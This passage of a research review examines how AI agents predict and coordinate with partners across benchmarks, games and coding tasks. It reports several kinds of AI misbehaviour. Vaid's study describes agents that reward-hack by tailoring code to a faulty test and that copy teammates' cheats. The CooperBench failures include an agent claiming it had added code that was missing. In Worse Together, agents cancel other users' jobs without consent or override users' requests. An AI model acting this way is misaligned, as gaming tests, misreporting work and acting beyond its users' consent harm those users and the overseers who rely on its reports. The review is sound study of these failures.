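The agents plan at different moments, so one is usually in the middle of an action when the other predicts what it will do next. The researchers therefore scored the forecasts in two ways. Under *lenient scoring*, a forecast counts as correct if it names either the partner's current action or the one that follows. Under *strict scoring*, only the following action counts. For example, if an agent is carrying a cup to a table and will then put it down, a forecast that it will walk to the table is correct only under lenient scoring.

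The table shows how often the robot correctly predicted the "person's" actions under lenient scoring. The type of action is a word such as "pick up" or "walk", and the whole action also includes the kind of object and place.

| Model | Type, with no extra information | Type, with both kinds | Whole action, with no extra information | Whole action, with both kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32% | 38% | 16% | 17% |
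| Llama 3.1 70B (compressed) | 39% | 56% | 22% | 34% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 38% | 52% | 17% | 28% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 28% | 49% | 13% | 29% |

Strict scoring lowered accuracy in predicting the type of action by more than a third on average. The best result under it was 35 per cent, or 46 per cent when the agents knew where everything was. For the larger Llama model, the benefit of seeing the partner's state also fell, from about 14 points to 7. An agent that sees a description such as "walking in the hallway" learns what its partner is doing now, but much less about what the partner will do on arrival.

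Agents that talked more about their partner did not necessarily work better with it. Without instructions to predict, the better models mentioned their partner more often, with mentions ranging from 10 per cent of the robot's planning steps for the small Llama model to 39 per cent for DeepSeek. With the instructions, mentions rose to between 55 and 100 per cent, while success fell. The amount of partner reasoning in an agent's written explanation is therefore a poor measure of cooperation when a developer has asked for such reasoning.

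### Why prediction lowered success

The most obvious explanation is that agents predict their partners' actions wrongly. An agent that expects its partner to fetch the last plate may move on to something else, so nobody fetches it. Two results fit this explanation. Wasted effort fell in 11 of the 16 comparisons, so agents often duplicated less work even as they completed fewer tasks. DeepSeek's loss also shrank from 7.1 points to 2.4 as better information made its forecasts more accurate.

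Such errors matter because a task fails if a single item is missing, whereas doing something twice only wastes time. Suppose leaving a job undone is five times as bad as duplicating it. If a forecast is right with probability p, an agent should leave the job to its partner only when p > 5(1 − p), or when p is above 83 per cent. None of the models came close to that accuracy when forecasting whole actions. They would have done better to ignore their forecasts until they saw their partner start the job.

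However, accuracy cannot be the whole explanation. The larger Llama model made the best forecasts of the four when it had both kinds of information, yet prediction lowered its score by 4.7 points in that case and by only 3.1 when it had neither. Its losses fell to between 0.6 and 1.6 points only when it had the location of every object. The smaller model still lost between 2.3 and 6.2 points under those conditions.

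Agents that predicted their partner's actions also had longer prompts, and longer prompts can distract a model. Their prompts included instructions for predicting, a list of the partner's possible actions, and their own past predictions. But length alone is an unlikely cause, except perhaps for the smallest model, because descriptions of the partner's state also lengthened the prompt and did not lower the success of the three stronger models.

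A tight limit on reply length may have mattered more than wrong forecasts. The models could write at most 250 tokens (short pieces of text) at each planning step, whether or not they had to predict. An agent that first reasons about its partner has less room to reason about its own work. Szlatincsán and colleagues did not vary the limit, and their design cannot separate the two effects. A useful comparison would be with agents that write an equally long forecast of something irrelevant to the task.

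### Coding agents that cannot see each other's work

In the household tasks, agents could sometimes see each other but could not talk. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, January 2026) is a benchmark that tests coding agents under the opposite conditions. Two agents receive copies of the same software project, and each must add a different feature. They can send messages at any time but cannot see each other's copy. In one example, an agent has to keep images editable after saving, while its partner has to add a feature that makes a backup whenever someone overwrites a file. The features are compatible, but both require changes to the code that saves an image.

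The benchmark has 652 tasks from 12 software libraries. When the agents finish, a program merges their changes and tests both features. The pair succeeds only if everything works. The researchers also gave both features to a single agent.

| Model | One agent adds both features | Two agents add one each |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48% | 28% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 26% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 36% | 14% |
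| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 22% | 13% |
| Qwen3-30B | 6% | 5% |

The gap was widest for tasks of medium difficulty. On a selection of 46 tasks, success fell further as teams grew, from 69 per cent with two agents to 47 per cent with three and 30 per cent with four.

A single agent has an unfair advantage in this comparison because it reads both descriptions and sees all the code, so any pair that has to work separately would be expected to do somewhat worse. In a later version, presented at a conference in October 2026, Khatua and colleagues tested pairs of human developers under the same restrictions. The human pairs solved about nine tasks in ten, while the agents solved three, so splitting the work does not alone explain the agents' poor results. Even when each agent could build its own feature alone, the best models failed about half the time when working together.

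To find the causes, the researchers read the records of 50 failed attempts:

- **False expectations (42 per cent).** One agent explained what it was doing, but its partner carried on as if that work did not exist. In one case, an agent planned to use a function that its partner was writing, and the partner told it exactly where the new code would go. The agent still wrote its own part as though the partner's code would be absent, and the changes did not fit together.
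- **Broken commitments (32 per cent).** An agent promised to add a check at particular lines and later reported that it had done so. The check was missing from the merged code.
- **Poor communication (26 per cent).** An agent asked its partner which of two approaches it preferred and received no answer, so both continued on their own assumptions.

The false expectations are, broadly, failures to predict a partner, but they differ from the wrong forecasts in the household tasks because the agent already had the information and failed to use it. Khatua and colleagues suggest that training may contribute to this, though their study did not test the idea. Developers train models to be cautious about claims the models cannot verify. This is sensible when a user might be misleading them, but a coding agent that cannot see its partner's files has to rely on such claims.

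### Newer results on the same tasks

The models in the original study are now more than a year old. *Relic* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports newer results on 47 of the tasks, comparing single agents with pairs that used the same model. A single agent solved 26 of them, and an ordinary pair again solved fewer.

A pair using Du and colleagues' own system, Relic, solved 28 tasks, only two more than a single agent, which could be luck. Relic's agents propose working rules after something goes wrong, such as requiring a review whenever an agent changes code that others use. Once the team approves a rule, the software assigns the review and can block a change that lacks it, so the agents depend less on predicting whether a partner will remember its promise.

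On the full benchmark, excluding 183 tasks that Du and colleagues considered broken, Relic solved 371 of 469 tasks, or 79 per cent. Because of this exclusion, the figure is not directly comparable with GPT-5's 28 per cent. If GPT-5 had failed all the excluded tasks, it would have scored about 39 per cent as a pair and 67 per cent as a single agent on the rest. The original scores may therefore understate what both the pair and the single agent could do, but the gap between them would remain.

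### Agreeing on what words mean

Partners can also fail because they use the same words differently. *The Collaboration Gap* (Davidson, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) tested 32 models on mazes of 36 squares. Two agents each received a map with about half the squares hidden, and the two maps together showed the whole maze. The agents could talk freely but had to agree on every move. The researchers also gave both maps to a single agent to check whether the model could combine them at all.

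Almost every model did worse with a copy of itself than alone. Many of the failures came from the agents' descriptions of the maze. In one dialogue between two copies of Grok 3, the first gave each square's row and then its column, and the second read the numbers as column and then row. The start, (1, 1), and the goal, (5, 5), are the same in either order, so nothing alerted the agents to the mistake. As in the light-signal game described earlier, each agent assumed its own reading was correct.

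Pairs scored 1 for reaching the goal and received partial credit for getting closer. Two copies of OpenAI's o3 scored 0.88, while two copies of the smaller GPT-4.1 mini scored 0.39. When the two models worked together, they scored 0.77 if o3 spoke first and 0.62 if GPT-4.1 mini did. o3 usually began by defining a coordinate system, describing its whole map and asking for the missing squares. If GPT-4.1 mini began with a casual suggestion to move right, o3 tended to copy that style and discuss one step at a time.

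The researchers then let o3 write only the first message before replacing it with GPT-4.1 mini. This greatly improved the result, although o3 had seen only half the map and could not have revealed the route. Bringing in o3 later helped less. A clear opening makes prediction easier for both partners, because neither has to guess how the other will read a pair of numbers. The study shows that solving a problem alone and solving it with a partner are partly separate skills, although its newest models date from 2025 and the size of the gap may have changed.

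### Stating a plan or inferring it

Agents that can talk can tell each other their plans before they act, when there is no behaviour yet to infer those plans from. But a message helps only if the partner understands and uses it and the sender does what it said, so agents may still need to infer each other's plans.

Agents in CooperBench spent up to a fifth of their steps communicating, yet Khatua and colleagues found no significant difference in success when they removed the message tool. The messages did reduce conflicts in which both agents edited the same lines. When an agent stated a plan in its first message, 29 per cent of attempts had such a conflict, compared with 52 per cent otherwise. Successful pairs also mentioned more files and line numbers. These are correlations, so better agents writing better messages may explain part of the difference.

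Two agents can avoid editing the same lines and still write features that don't work together. In one case, the agents agreed on who would edit what but never discussed the values their code should use, and the merged program failed. A useful message therefore has to cover the decisions that affect the partner's work, as well as where the edits will go.

An agent can sometimes check a partner's statement against other evidence. In one maze, Grok 3 mini proposed a move, and Gemini 2.5 Flash replied that a wall was in the way. Grok pointed out that the square was clear on the map Gemini had described earlier. Gemini checked, admitted the error and agreed to the move. In CooperBench, a coding agent could check a partner's claim about finished work only if the partner pasted the code into a message.

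Du and colleagues compared stated rules with enforced ones more directly. They gave rules developed by earlier teams to new teams of agents based on GPT-5.6 Terra. The teams' software behaved correctly in 25 per cent of the tests when agents had no rules, 35 per cent when they could read the rules, and 41 per cent when the software also enforced them. In this experiment, telling agents what others would expect of them accounted for more of the gain than enforcement did.

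Describing conventions to an agent helps most when its partner follows them. In experiments with Hanabi, Chirra and colleagues asked coding agents to write programs that would play with a bot that uses a published set of human conventions. Claude Fable 5.1's programs averaged 14.9 points out of 25 with this bot when the model had no description of the conventions, and 20.3 when it had one, which is close to the bot's score with a copy of itself. The description did not help the same model's programs play with bots trained on records of human games, and their score fell from 19.3 to 18.2.

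Agents also have to choose to share information. *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026) examines agents that share a memory store but are not told to coordinate through it. GPT-6 Astra coordinated in all 50 valid trials and the small GPT-5 nano in 45 of 49, while one of Google's larger models never did. The main difference was whether the agents wrote anything in the store. Some also failed to check it again after their partner had written something. A capable model can therefore be a poor partner simply because it does not share its plans.

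None of these studies compares stated and inferred plans in the same task. The household agents could not send messages, and the coding agents could not watch each other. The evidence still suggests combining the two approaches, with an agent stating what it will do and its partner watching for signs that it has done so.

### Why the results differ

Asking agents to think about one another clearly helped in some experiments. Telling agents to consider the others nearly eliminated deadlock in Hasan and BusiReddyGari's experiment, and predicting the partner helped Yuan and colleagues' agents divide targets. Riedl's *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2025) describes a similar effect in a guessing game. Each agent in a group proposes a number, the numbers have to add up to a hidden target, and the group learns only whether its total was too high or too low. Agents given distinct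 personas and told to think about what the others might do made complementary choices. Personas alone made the agents consistently different but did not produce the same coordination towards the group's goal.

In all three of these experiments, the main difficulty is that similar agents tend to do the same thing. Thinking about the others can break that pattern even if an agent predicts them poorly. The resulting tendency to hold back can help at the table, where an agent that waits unnecessarily loses only a turn, but it can do harm in a home, where an agent that wrongly leaves a plate to its partner may cause the whole task to fail.

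A forecast is most useful when it adds information the agent cannot observe. An agent that can see its partner picking up a plate gains little from predicting that action. If the partner is in another room, a forecast could be more valuable, but it is also more likely to be wrong. In the household tasks, prediction hurt DeepSeek's performance most when its partner was in another room. Coding agents cannot see their partners' work at all, so they rely on what their partners tell them.

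Cross and colleagues' agent gives priority to hypotheses that have already predicted its partner's behavior correctly. The household agents acted on each new prediction immediately, and their program did not track how accurate earlier predictions had been. This is probably the most important practical difference between the two designs, but the studies also used different models, tasks and partners, so comparing them cannot prove it.

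Most of the negative results come from models that are small or no longer current. In Chirra and colleagues' study, coding agents wrote programs, some of which modelled their partners, and the newest models wrote the programs that worked best. The agents could also test and revise their work, and in some runs Claude Fable 5.1 built alternative partners to find out where its program would fail. An agent that has to forecast and act in a single 250-token reply cannot test or revise its work in this way.

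When Chirra and colleagues asked for programs that would score as high as possible with a copy of themselves, more capable models wrote programs with a larger gap between their scores with copies and their scores with independently written partners. When asked for programs that would work with such partners, more capable models wrote more compatible ones. A stronger model can therefore be a more specialised or a more adaptable partner, depending on what the developer asks for.

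## When partners' interests differ

The coding agents in CooperBench passed or failed as a pair, so neither had a reason to use its predictions against the other. Partners with separate interests can gain from doing so. For example, a seller who can tell how much a buyer wants an orange can charge more for it.

### Prediction and concern for the partner

*Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment* (Albarracin, Pae and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent with separate parts for predicting its partner and for caring about the partner's outcome, so the researchers could change one without changing the other. Two agents play 100 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, choosing at the same time in each round whether to cooperate or defect.

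| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 3 points each | Agent 0, partner 5 |
| Agent defects | Agent 5, partner 0 | 1 point each |

In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent gets more points in a round by defecting, whatever its partner does. But two agents that both defect each get fewer points than two that both cooperate.

An agent values each action as follows:

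V = (1 − λ) × own expected payoff + λ × partner's expected payoff

The weight λ ranges from 0, where only the agent's own payoff counts, to 1, where only the partner's does. The agents on the ring instead gave less weight to their private targets, without ever valuing their partner's success for its own sake.

The agent predicts what its partner will do by keeping many hypotheses about its partner. Each hypothesis specifies how inclined the partner is to cooperate, how strongly it returns cooperation, how consistently it acts and how much weight it gives to others. After every round, the agent updates these hypotheses with Bayes' rule. While the hypotheses disagree, the agent relies more on a simpler prediction based on the history of play. The agent also gets a bonus for actions that should reveal the partner's own λ.

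Suppose the agent expects its partner to cooperate with probability q. Cooperating instead of defecting costs the agent 1 + q points and gives the partner 4 − q points. The advantage of cooperating is therefore:

V(cooperate) − V(defect) = λ(4 − q) − (1 − λ)(1 + q) = 5λ − 1 − q

At λ = 0, this is negative for every q. A better prediction changes q but cannot make cooperation worthwhile. The table shows the results of 25 simulated runs for each pair.

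| Pair | Rounds in which both cooperated | Rounds in which both defected |
|---|---|---|
| λ = 0, simple prediction | 0% | 100% |
| λ = 0, learned model of the partner | 0% | 96% |
| λ = 0.6, learned model of the partner | 95% | 0% |

The payoffs guarantee most of this result, because these agents consider only the current round. Intermediate weights are more informative. Learning about the partner raised mutual cooperation from 1.5 to 19.5 per cent of rounds when both agents had λ = 0.3, and from 28.5 to 53 per cent when both had λ = 0.4. It made no difference at λ = 0.5. Albarracin and colleagues describe the benefit of learning as modest, which fits their tests with a partner fixed at λ = 0.7, where the largest gain was about 6 percentage points. The gain was considerably larger between equal partners near the threshold, though some of it may come from the bonus for finding out about the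 partner, since only the learning agents received it.

### Looking further ahead

Predicting a partner's actions can matter even to a selfish agent, if the agent plans ahead and the partner responds to how it is treated. One such partner plays *tit-for-tat*, a strategy that starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move. With λ = 0.3, an agent that planned only for the current round cooperated with tit-for-tat 47 per cent of the time. When it planned two rounds ahead, it cooperated 95 per cent of the time, and its average payoff rose from about 2.4 to 2.9 points per round.

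With other partners, planning ahead slightly reduced cooperation. When both agents had λ = 0.4 and one of them planned three rounds ahead instead of one, mutual cooperation fell from 53 to 46 per cent. These partners hardly reacted to the planning agent's previous move, so cooperating in one round did not improve its payoff in later rounds. At λ = 0.5 and above, the planning horizon made almost no difference.

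With the same payoffs, an agent can cooperate without caring about its partner. Suppose an agent with λ = 0 expects tit-for-tat to cooperate in this round and plans two rounds ahead. If it defects twice, it gets 5 points and then 1. If it cooperates first and then defects, it gets 3 and then 5, which is two points more in total. If it makes a new two-round plan after every round, it will keep postponing the defection. Prediction therefore failed to produce cooperation in the main comparison partly because the selfish agents were short-sighted.

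### When concern goes unreturned

An agent with λ = 0.6 kept cooperating while selfish partners defected, and earned 4.99 points less per round than they did. It earned nothing against a program that always defected, even though it predicted the defections almost perfectly.

The formula explains why the accurate forecast did not help. With λ = 0.6, the advantage of cooperating is 1 if the agent expects cooperation and 2 if it expects defection. Recognising a defector makes this agent more willing to cooperate, because defecting against a defector gains it less and lowers its partner's payoff more than defecting against a cooperator would. Albarracin and colleagues suggest letting λ fall when a partner turns out to be selfish, but λ is fixed in their agent.

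### Misleading a partner's inference

A partner can also shape the evidence that others use to predict it. *Deceptive Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* (2021) describes two ways to do this. In *exaggeration*, an agent acts as if it were heading for a decoy goal. In *ambiguity*, it acts so that an observer finds every goal equally likely. Both make the agent's true goal harder to infer, whereas the leader's detour in the maze made its goal easier to infer.

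Alon, Schulz and colleagues (2023), in *A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences*, studied exaggeration with a simulated buyer and seller. The buyer first walks to an apple or an orange, losing 1 point per step, and eats it. The seller watches, infers which fruit the buyer prefers, and sets a price for each. The buyer then buys one. The two fruits' values add up to 10, as do their distances and their prices.

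Suppose the orange is worth 9 to the buyer and is 8 steps away, while the apple is worth 1 and is 2 steps away. The seller knows the distances but initially considers every possible split of the values equally likely. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that nobody acts at random and that the seller sets the prices that maximize expected revenue.

The orange is six steps further away, so a buyer who gave no thought to the seller would take it only if it were worth more than 8. A seller that sees the buyer take the orange can therefore safely charge 8. If the buyer takes the apple, the seller concludes that the orange is worth less than 8, and its best price is 4.5.

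| | Honest buyer | Bluffing buyer |
|---|---|---|
| First fruit | Orange | Apple |
| Gain from the first fruit | 9 − 8 = 1 | 1 − 2 = −1 |
| Later price of the orange | 8 | 4.5 |
| Gain from buying the orange | 9 − 8 = 1 | 9 − 4.5 = 4.5 |
| Total | 2 | 3.5 |

The buyer gives up 2 points at the start to save 3.5 later. In the simulations, which include some randomness, a buyer that modelled how the seller would interpret its choices bluffed in this way when the fruit it liked less was close by. A seller that expected the bluff stopped drawing conclusions from the buyer's choices and priced both fruits the same. Alon and colleagues attribute the deception to theory of mind combined with conflicting interests, not to theory of mind alone.

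Too much suspicion is also harmful, as Alon, Schulz and colleagues (2024) found using a 12-round game in *(Mal)adaptive Mentalizing in the Cognitive Hierarchy, and Its Link to Paranoia*. In each round, a sender offers a receiver a share of some money, and neither gets anything if the receiver refuses. A simple sender starts low and raises its offer after a refusal, so the receiver should hold out for more. A random sender ignores refusals, so the receiver should accept any offer that meets its minimum. A more sophisticated sender can exploit this difference by opening with an unusually high offer to pass as random, then offering very little. The receiver accepts because it sees no point in refusing.

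A receiver that expected this trick recognised it, and bluffed in turn by pretending to be more demanding than it was. But it did poorly with simple senders because none of its hypotheses fitted them. It mistook their low offers for random ones and accepted them, so it never discovered that refusing would have brought better offers. It also took about five rounds to recognise a truly random sender, while a less suspicious receiver took two.

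### Recognising reliable partners

An agent can also use prediction to protect itself, by working out which partners are worth cooperating with. Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind*, designed an agent called the Bayesian Reciprocator, whose concern for a partner depends on what it infers about that partner:

V = own payoff + b × partner's payoff

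Here b is the agent's belief that its partner values others as it does. It starts at 0.5 and changes with the partner's behaviour. In the prisoner's dilemma above, an agent that cooperates with a partner who is about to defect gives up 1 point and gives the partner 4. The Reciprocator would therefore cooperate with such a partner only while b was above 0.25, and repeated defections would soon push b below that.

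A partner may refuse to help because it is selfish, or because it has come to believe that the agent is selfish. To tell which, the agent has to consider what its partner believes about it. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues avoid an endless chain of beliefs about beliefs by having each agent work out what anyone would conclude from the events both partners have seen.

The Reciprocator was tested in simulated populations of ten agents, in which more successful types tended to spread. How much an agent gave up by helping, and how much the other gained, varied from one encounter to the next. Selfish agents dominated when each pair met fewer than three times, but the Reciprocator became the most common type when pairs met three or more times. In games of nine rounds, it kept its advantage over selfish agents as long as fewer than about 30 per cent of actions were random errors. It could also learn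 by watching how others treated one another, so cooperation survived among agents that met only once if enough of their actions were public.

This last result depends on agents seeing the same things. Selfish agents took over when agents misperceived 7.5 per cent or more of the actions they watched. The Reciprocator also cares only about agents it recognises as its own type, so it could withhold help from a well-meaning partner that cooperates on different terms.

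Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues argue that nobody can fake the Reciprocator's behaviour without adopting it. But their agent's list of possible types included every type in the simulation, and none of those types would cooperate to win trust and then betray it. A partner that did so could mislead the Reciprocator much as the buyer misleads the seller.

Whether an agent benefits from such a betrayal depends on the cost of deception. In *Coevolution of Deception and Preferences*, Heller and Mohlin (2020) modelled populations in which the ability to deceive evolves alongside preferences. They show that, under certain assumptions, an outcome that is best for the group is stable only if the gain from breaking away is smaller than the effective cost of deception. In the prisoner's dilemma above, an agent gains 2 points by defecting on a cooperator. Better recognition of false signals can therefore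 support cooperation by raising the effective cost of deception.

### Copying a teammate's cheating

Partners can also be a bad influence without trying to mislead anyone. A highly susceptible cook would copy its partner's mistakes. Vaid (2026) found in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* that language-model agents can learn to cheat from one another.

Vaid gave coding agents problems in which one of the visible tests was wrong, so every correct program failed it. The instructions prohibited agents from tailoring their code to the tests and required them to report any task they could not complete as specified. Among agents using the model GPT-5.6 Luna, 7 per cent cheated when they worked alone. In teams, agents could read a record of their teammates' programs and whether the system had accepted them. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat in this record, 94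 per cent cheated too, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work.

A cheat could lead other agents to cheat even after it was rejected. An AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, yet 34 per cent of the agents that then saw a cheat in the record also cheated. A warning from an honest teammate worked much better if it came before the system accepted the cheat. After a warning, 20 per cent of agents cheated when the cheat had no label, compared with 82 per cent when it was marked as accepted.

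Cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents in which one agent cheated from the start. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest. But when the networks moved on to a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. In a separate experiment, 70 per cent of agents that had seen a cheat accepted went on to cheat on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32 per cent of agents that had seen no cheat. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figure was 39 per cent.

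Models differed widely. A single accepted cheat raised GPT-5.6 Terra's cheating rate from 17 to 58 per cent, while Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 trials and never cheated. Opus 5.5's result may not hold for other Claude models or tasks, since Vaid cites another study in which the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

These experiments show that agents imitate behaviour, but they do not test whether an agent infers its teammate's goal and adopts it. Vaid offers two explanations, that the "accepted" label works as permission and that the record supplies a method that passes the test. There is evidence for both, because the label strongly affected copying but many agents also copied rejected cheats. Neither explanation requires the agent to infer what its teammate wanted. Agents copied a cheat in all 84 trials when the record presented it as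 a teammate's work, and in 72 of 84 when it presented the same code as their own earlier attempt. A researcher could test goal inference by keeping the code and label the same and varying the evidence about the teammate's goal.

### Separate agents for separate users

Vaid's agents all worked on the same problem. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied agents that each serve a different user but draw on the same limited resource, and compared these teams with a single coordinator that served everyone. The table gives results for teams whose agents could message each other, as a percentage of the best possible outcome. For the clinic, it gives the percentage of cases in which both the urgent patient got an appointment in time and the patient who made way got a new one.

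| Shared resource | Claude Opus 5: coordinator | Claude Opus 5: team | Claude Sonnet 5: coordinator | Claude Sonnet 5: team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers' overnight AI budget | 64 | 30 | 32 | 12 |
| Queue for adding software fixes before a release | 92 | 81 | 93 | 78 |
| Fully booked clinic | 84.3 | 70.5 | 74.2 | 65.3 |

In a fourth setting, personal assistants arranged a group meal or trip, and one user had a particular request, such as ordering only a side dish. The coordinator honoured the request about twice as often as the team did.

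Some agents did too little, and others interfered with other users' work. As teams sharing the AI budget grew from four agents to sixteen, the proportion of Sonnet 5 agents that took any action fell from 66 to 10 per cent. GPT and Qwen agents stopped or cut back other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than others of the same scenario, so a good result for the group can hide unfair treatment of individual users. In the group bookings, at least one agent overrode the special request in 65 to 77 per cent of team runs, depending on the model.

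It is unclear how much of the gap comes from differing interests, because the coordinator could also see every user's request, and Paliskara and colleagues did not test separate agents that all had the same interests. Several results suggest that information and follow-through mattered a lot. In the clinic, the gap was at most 4 percentage points for three of the five models when each patient gave all the relevant facts in one call. In the group bookings, the special request almost always reached the agent that completed the order, but that agent had the message in view in only 47 to 67 per cent of runs.

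Simple procedures raised success rates. Paliskara and colleagues reran failed group bookings, this time blocking agents from completing an order until they had read their messages. With this change, 73 per cent of the reruns with Opus 5 and 62 per cent with Sonnet 5 succeeded, compared with 46 and 30 per cent without it. In the clinic, instructions to book urgent patients for the same day and to act on information from relatives raised the teams' success rate to 95 per cent with Opus 5 and 92 per cent with Sonnet 5, well above the coordinators' rates.

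In the queue for software fixes, the agents also needed to know whose request should come first. Teams that knew the release manager's priorities and had a leader who dropped the least important fix at the start achieved 97 per cent of the best possible outcome. Opus 5 agents did about as well with the priorities alone. Predicting what every user wants and caring about them all cannot easily replace such a ranking, because an agent can do both and still not know which user should wait.

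## Testing whether prediction makes a team more cooperative and more predictable

A team score, such as the number of soups delivered, cannot show on its own whether agents cooperate or whether predicting each other helps them do so. A team can score well just because one agent does nearly everything while the other keeps out of the way.

### Why team reward misleads

*Who is Helping Whom?* (Biswas, Palod and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes *required cooperation*, where no agent can finish the task alone, from *non-required cooperation*, where one agent could. Of the Overcooked kitchens described earlier, Forced Coordination requires cooperation and Counter Circuit does not.

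Their measure of cooperation counts how often one agent's action makes the other's next action possible. If one cook puts an onion on the counter and the other picks it up, the two actions form an *interdependence*. It is *constructive* if it also meets two conditions:

- The object ends up contributing to the goal, as an onion does when it goes into a soup.
- The object does not go round in a loop. The giver never gets it back in the same state, and the receiver has not held it in that state before.

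The second condition stops two cooks from raising their score by passing an onion to and fro.

Biswas and colleagues tested four agents that earlier researchers had trained to work with strangers: COLE, MEP, HSP and Fictitious Co-Play (FCP). In Counter Circuit, COLE and HSP both scored 120 points when paired with copies of themselves, but COLE's pairs averaged 10.2 constructive handovers and HSP's averaged 1.8. The next table gives averages for the same agents working with people. An ignored offer is a handover that the person began and the agent did not take up.

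| Agent | Counter Circuit: score | Constructive handovers | Offers ignored | Forced Coordination: score | Constructive handovers | Offers ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COLE | 76 | 1.9 | 70% | 57 | 11.4 | 38% |
| MEP | 50 | 0.9 | 82% | 44 | 8.7 | 40% |
| HSP | 41 | 1.4 | 81% | 61 | 12.1 | 41% |
| FCP | 23 | 1.0 | 98% | 35 | 7.1 | 37% |

The correlation between score and constructive handovers was 0.81 in Forced Coordination and 0.19 in Counter Circuit. The first figure is less informative than it looks, because the cooks in Forced Coordination can deliver a soup only by handing over three onions and a plate. At 20 points per soup, the averages for every agent there come to about four handovers per soup, so the score and the handovers measure nearly the same thing. In Counter Circuit the two are only weakly related, so the score is a poor measure of cooperation.

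The measure misses help that involves no object. A cook that steps aside, or leaves the second pot free for its partner, gets no credit, although good prediction may produce this behaviour. More handovers are not always better, so a tester should report them next to the soup score. Biswas and colleagues also trained agents with a bonus for constructive handovers, which increased the handovers without noticeably lowering the soup score. Once a developer has trained an agent on a measure, a tester needs a different one to evaluate it.

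For tasks without handovers, *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) recommends measures from information theory, including *synergy*, the information that several agents provide only in combination. Suppose two agents each pick heads or tails at random and succeed if they match. An observer who sees only one choice learns nothing about the result, but one who sees both knows it. Synergy is not the same as cooperation either. In Riedl's number-guessing game, groups without personas or instructions to consider each other showed strong synergy over time but little coordinated alignment.

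### A test procedure

The procedure below has six steps. Steps 3 to 6 should each repeat step 2's comparison with prediction on and off. Otherwise the tester can learn, for example, that a team copes with strangers, but not whether prediction is the reason.

| Step | What to run | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Single agent | One agent does the whole task with the team's total computing budget | The team is no better than one of its members |
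| 2. Prediction off | The same agents have the same information but make no forecasts | The gain comes from the model, the information or extra reasoning |
| 3. Unfamiliar partners | Agents work with separately built agents and, if possible, people | The team depends on habits that only copies share |
| 4. Goal change | The partner switches goals without warning | The agent guesses once and never checks |
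| 5. Unequal knowledge | Only one partner knows the goal | Both agents work out the same plan without learning from each other |
| 6. Odd partner | The partner is idle, erratic or has unusual preferences | The agent succeeds only with a sensible or forgiving partner |

The tester should fix the settings, scores and number of runs in advance, to avoid the selection problem in Pöppel and colleagues' results. Detecting a small gain takes many runs. If a team succeeds 60 per cent of the time without prediction and 65 per cent with it, each version needs about 750 runs before the difference is twice its standard error. Starting both versions from the same situations reduces this number.

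*How Much Coordination Gain Is Real?* (2026) compared language-model agents with and without a channel for coordination, and detected no effect with the number of runs available. It distinguishes whether the whole system is worth deploying from whether coordination helped in the trials where it had an opportunity to. A tester can make the same distinction for prediction by marking, before looking at the results, the trials in which a forecast could have changed an agent's choice.

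When a task requires cooperation, a lone agent scores zero, so it is useless as a baseline. A single program that controls both bodies is a better baseline.

Several studies already include a version of step 2, as in Pöppel and colleagues' runs with a susceptibility of zero and Szlatincsán and colleagues' household tasks. With language models, the instruction to predict also brings extra text and reasoning. Researchers can separate the effects of these from the effect of the forecast by letting the agent make its forecast and then replacing it with one from a different run. If the team does just as well, the content of the forecast was not what helped. Maisto and colleagues used a similar control in their maze by making the agents' positions uninformative.

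Cross-play, which pairs programs with partners from other runs, can expose a serious weakness. In one of the newer Overcooked kitchens, programs written by Claude Opus 5 scored 209 with their own partner but 120 with a partner from another run, while programs written by Claude Fable 5.1 scored 231 and 218. Chirra and colleagues call success in this test "necessary, but not sufficient" for working with strangers, since all the partners come from the same source.

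An agent can fail with new partners because its training was too narrow, so failure does not prove that it lacks a model of its partner. Gessler and colleagues show this with a variant of the cat-or-dog game in which Alice presses any of several buttons. Each button has an odd-numbered and an even-numbered light bulb, and the animal determines which one lights up. Bob can always name the animal by checking whether the bulb's number is odd or even. Agents that had trained together still failed with new partners because they had learned only the bulbs their own partner used. A Bob trained with an Alice who pressed buttons at random succeeded with everyone. Including a task like this lets a tester tell whether agents fail because of narrow training or poor coordination.

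A language model's training data may also have included the benchmark. When Chirra and colleagues asked GPT-6 Astra to name the six kitchens, it got none right, yet its programs beat all the earlier methods. A model might have learned a kitchen without learning its name, so their results on newly designed kitchens are a better check for memorization.

Ghose and colleagues count the steps between a change of goal and the first correct guess of the new goal. They note that a method can guess correctly by chance. With three possible goals, an observer guessing at random at every step has an 87 per cent chance of being right at least once in five steps. It is safer to count the steps until the guess is correct and stays correct. The tester also needs runs in which the goal does not change, to measure how often the agent reports a change that did not happen.

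Replacing the partner is a related but sometimes much easier test. In *CooT* (2025), an Overcooked agent plays several games with one partner, then switches to another with different preferences. The agent needed 3.67 games on average to do as well as it would have without the switch. That is quick for learning a new style of play, but too slow for adapting to a partner that changes dishes in the middle of cooking.

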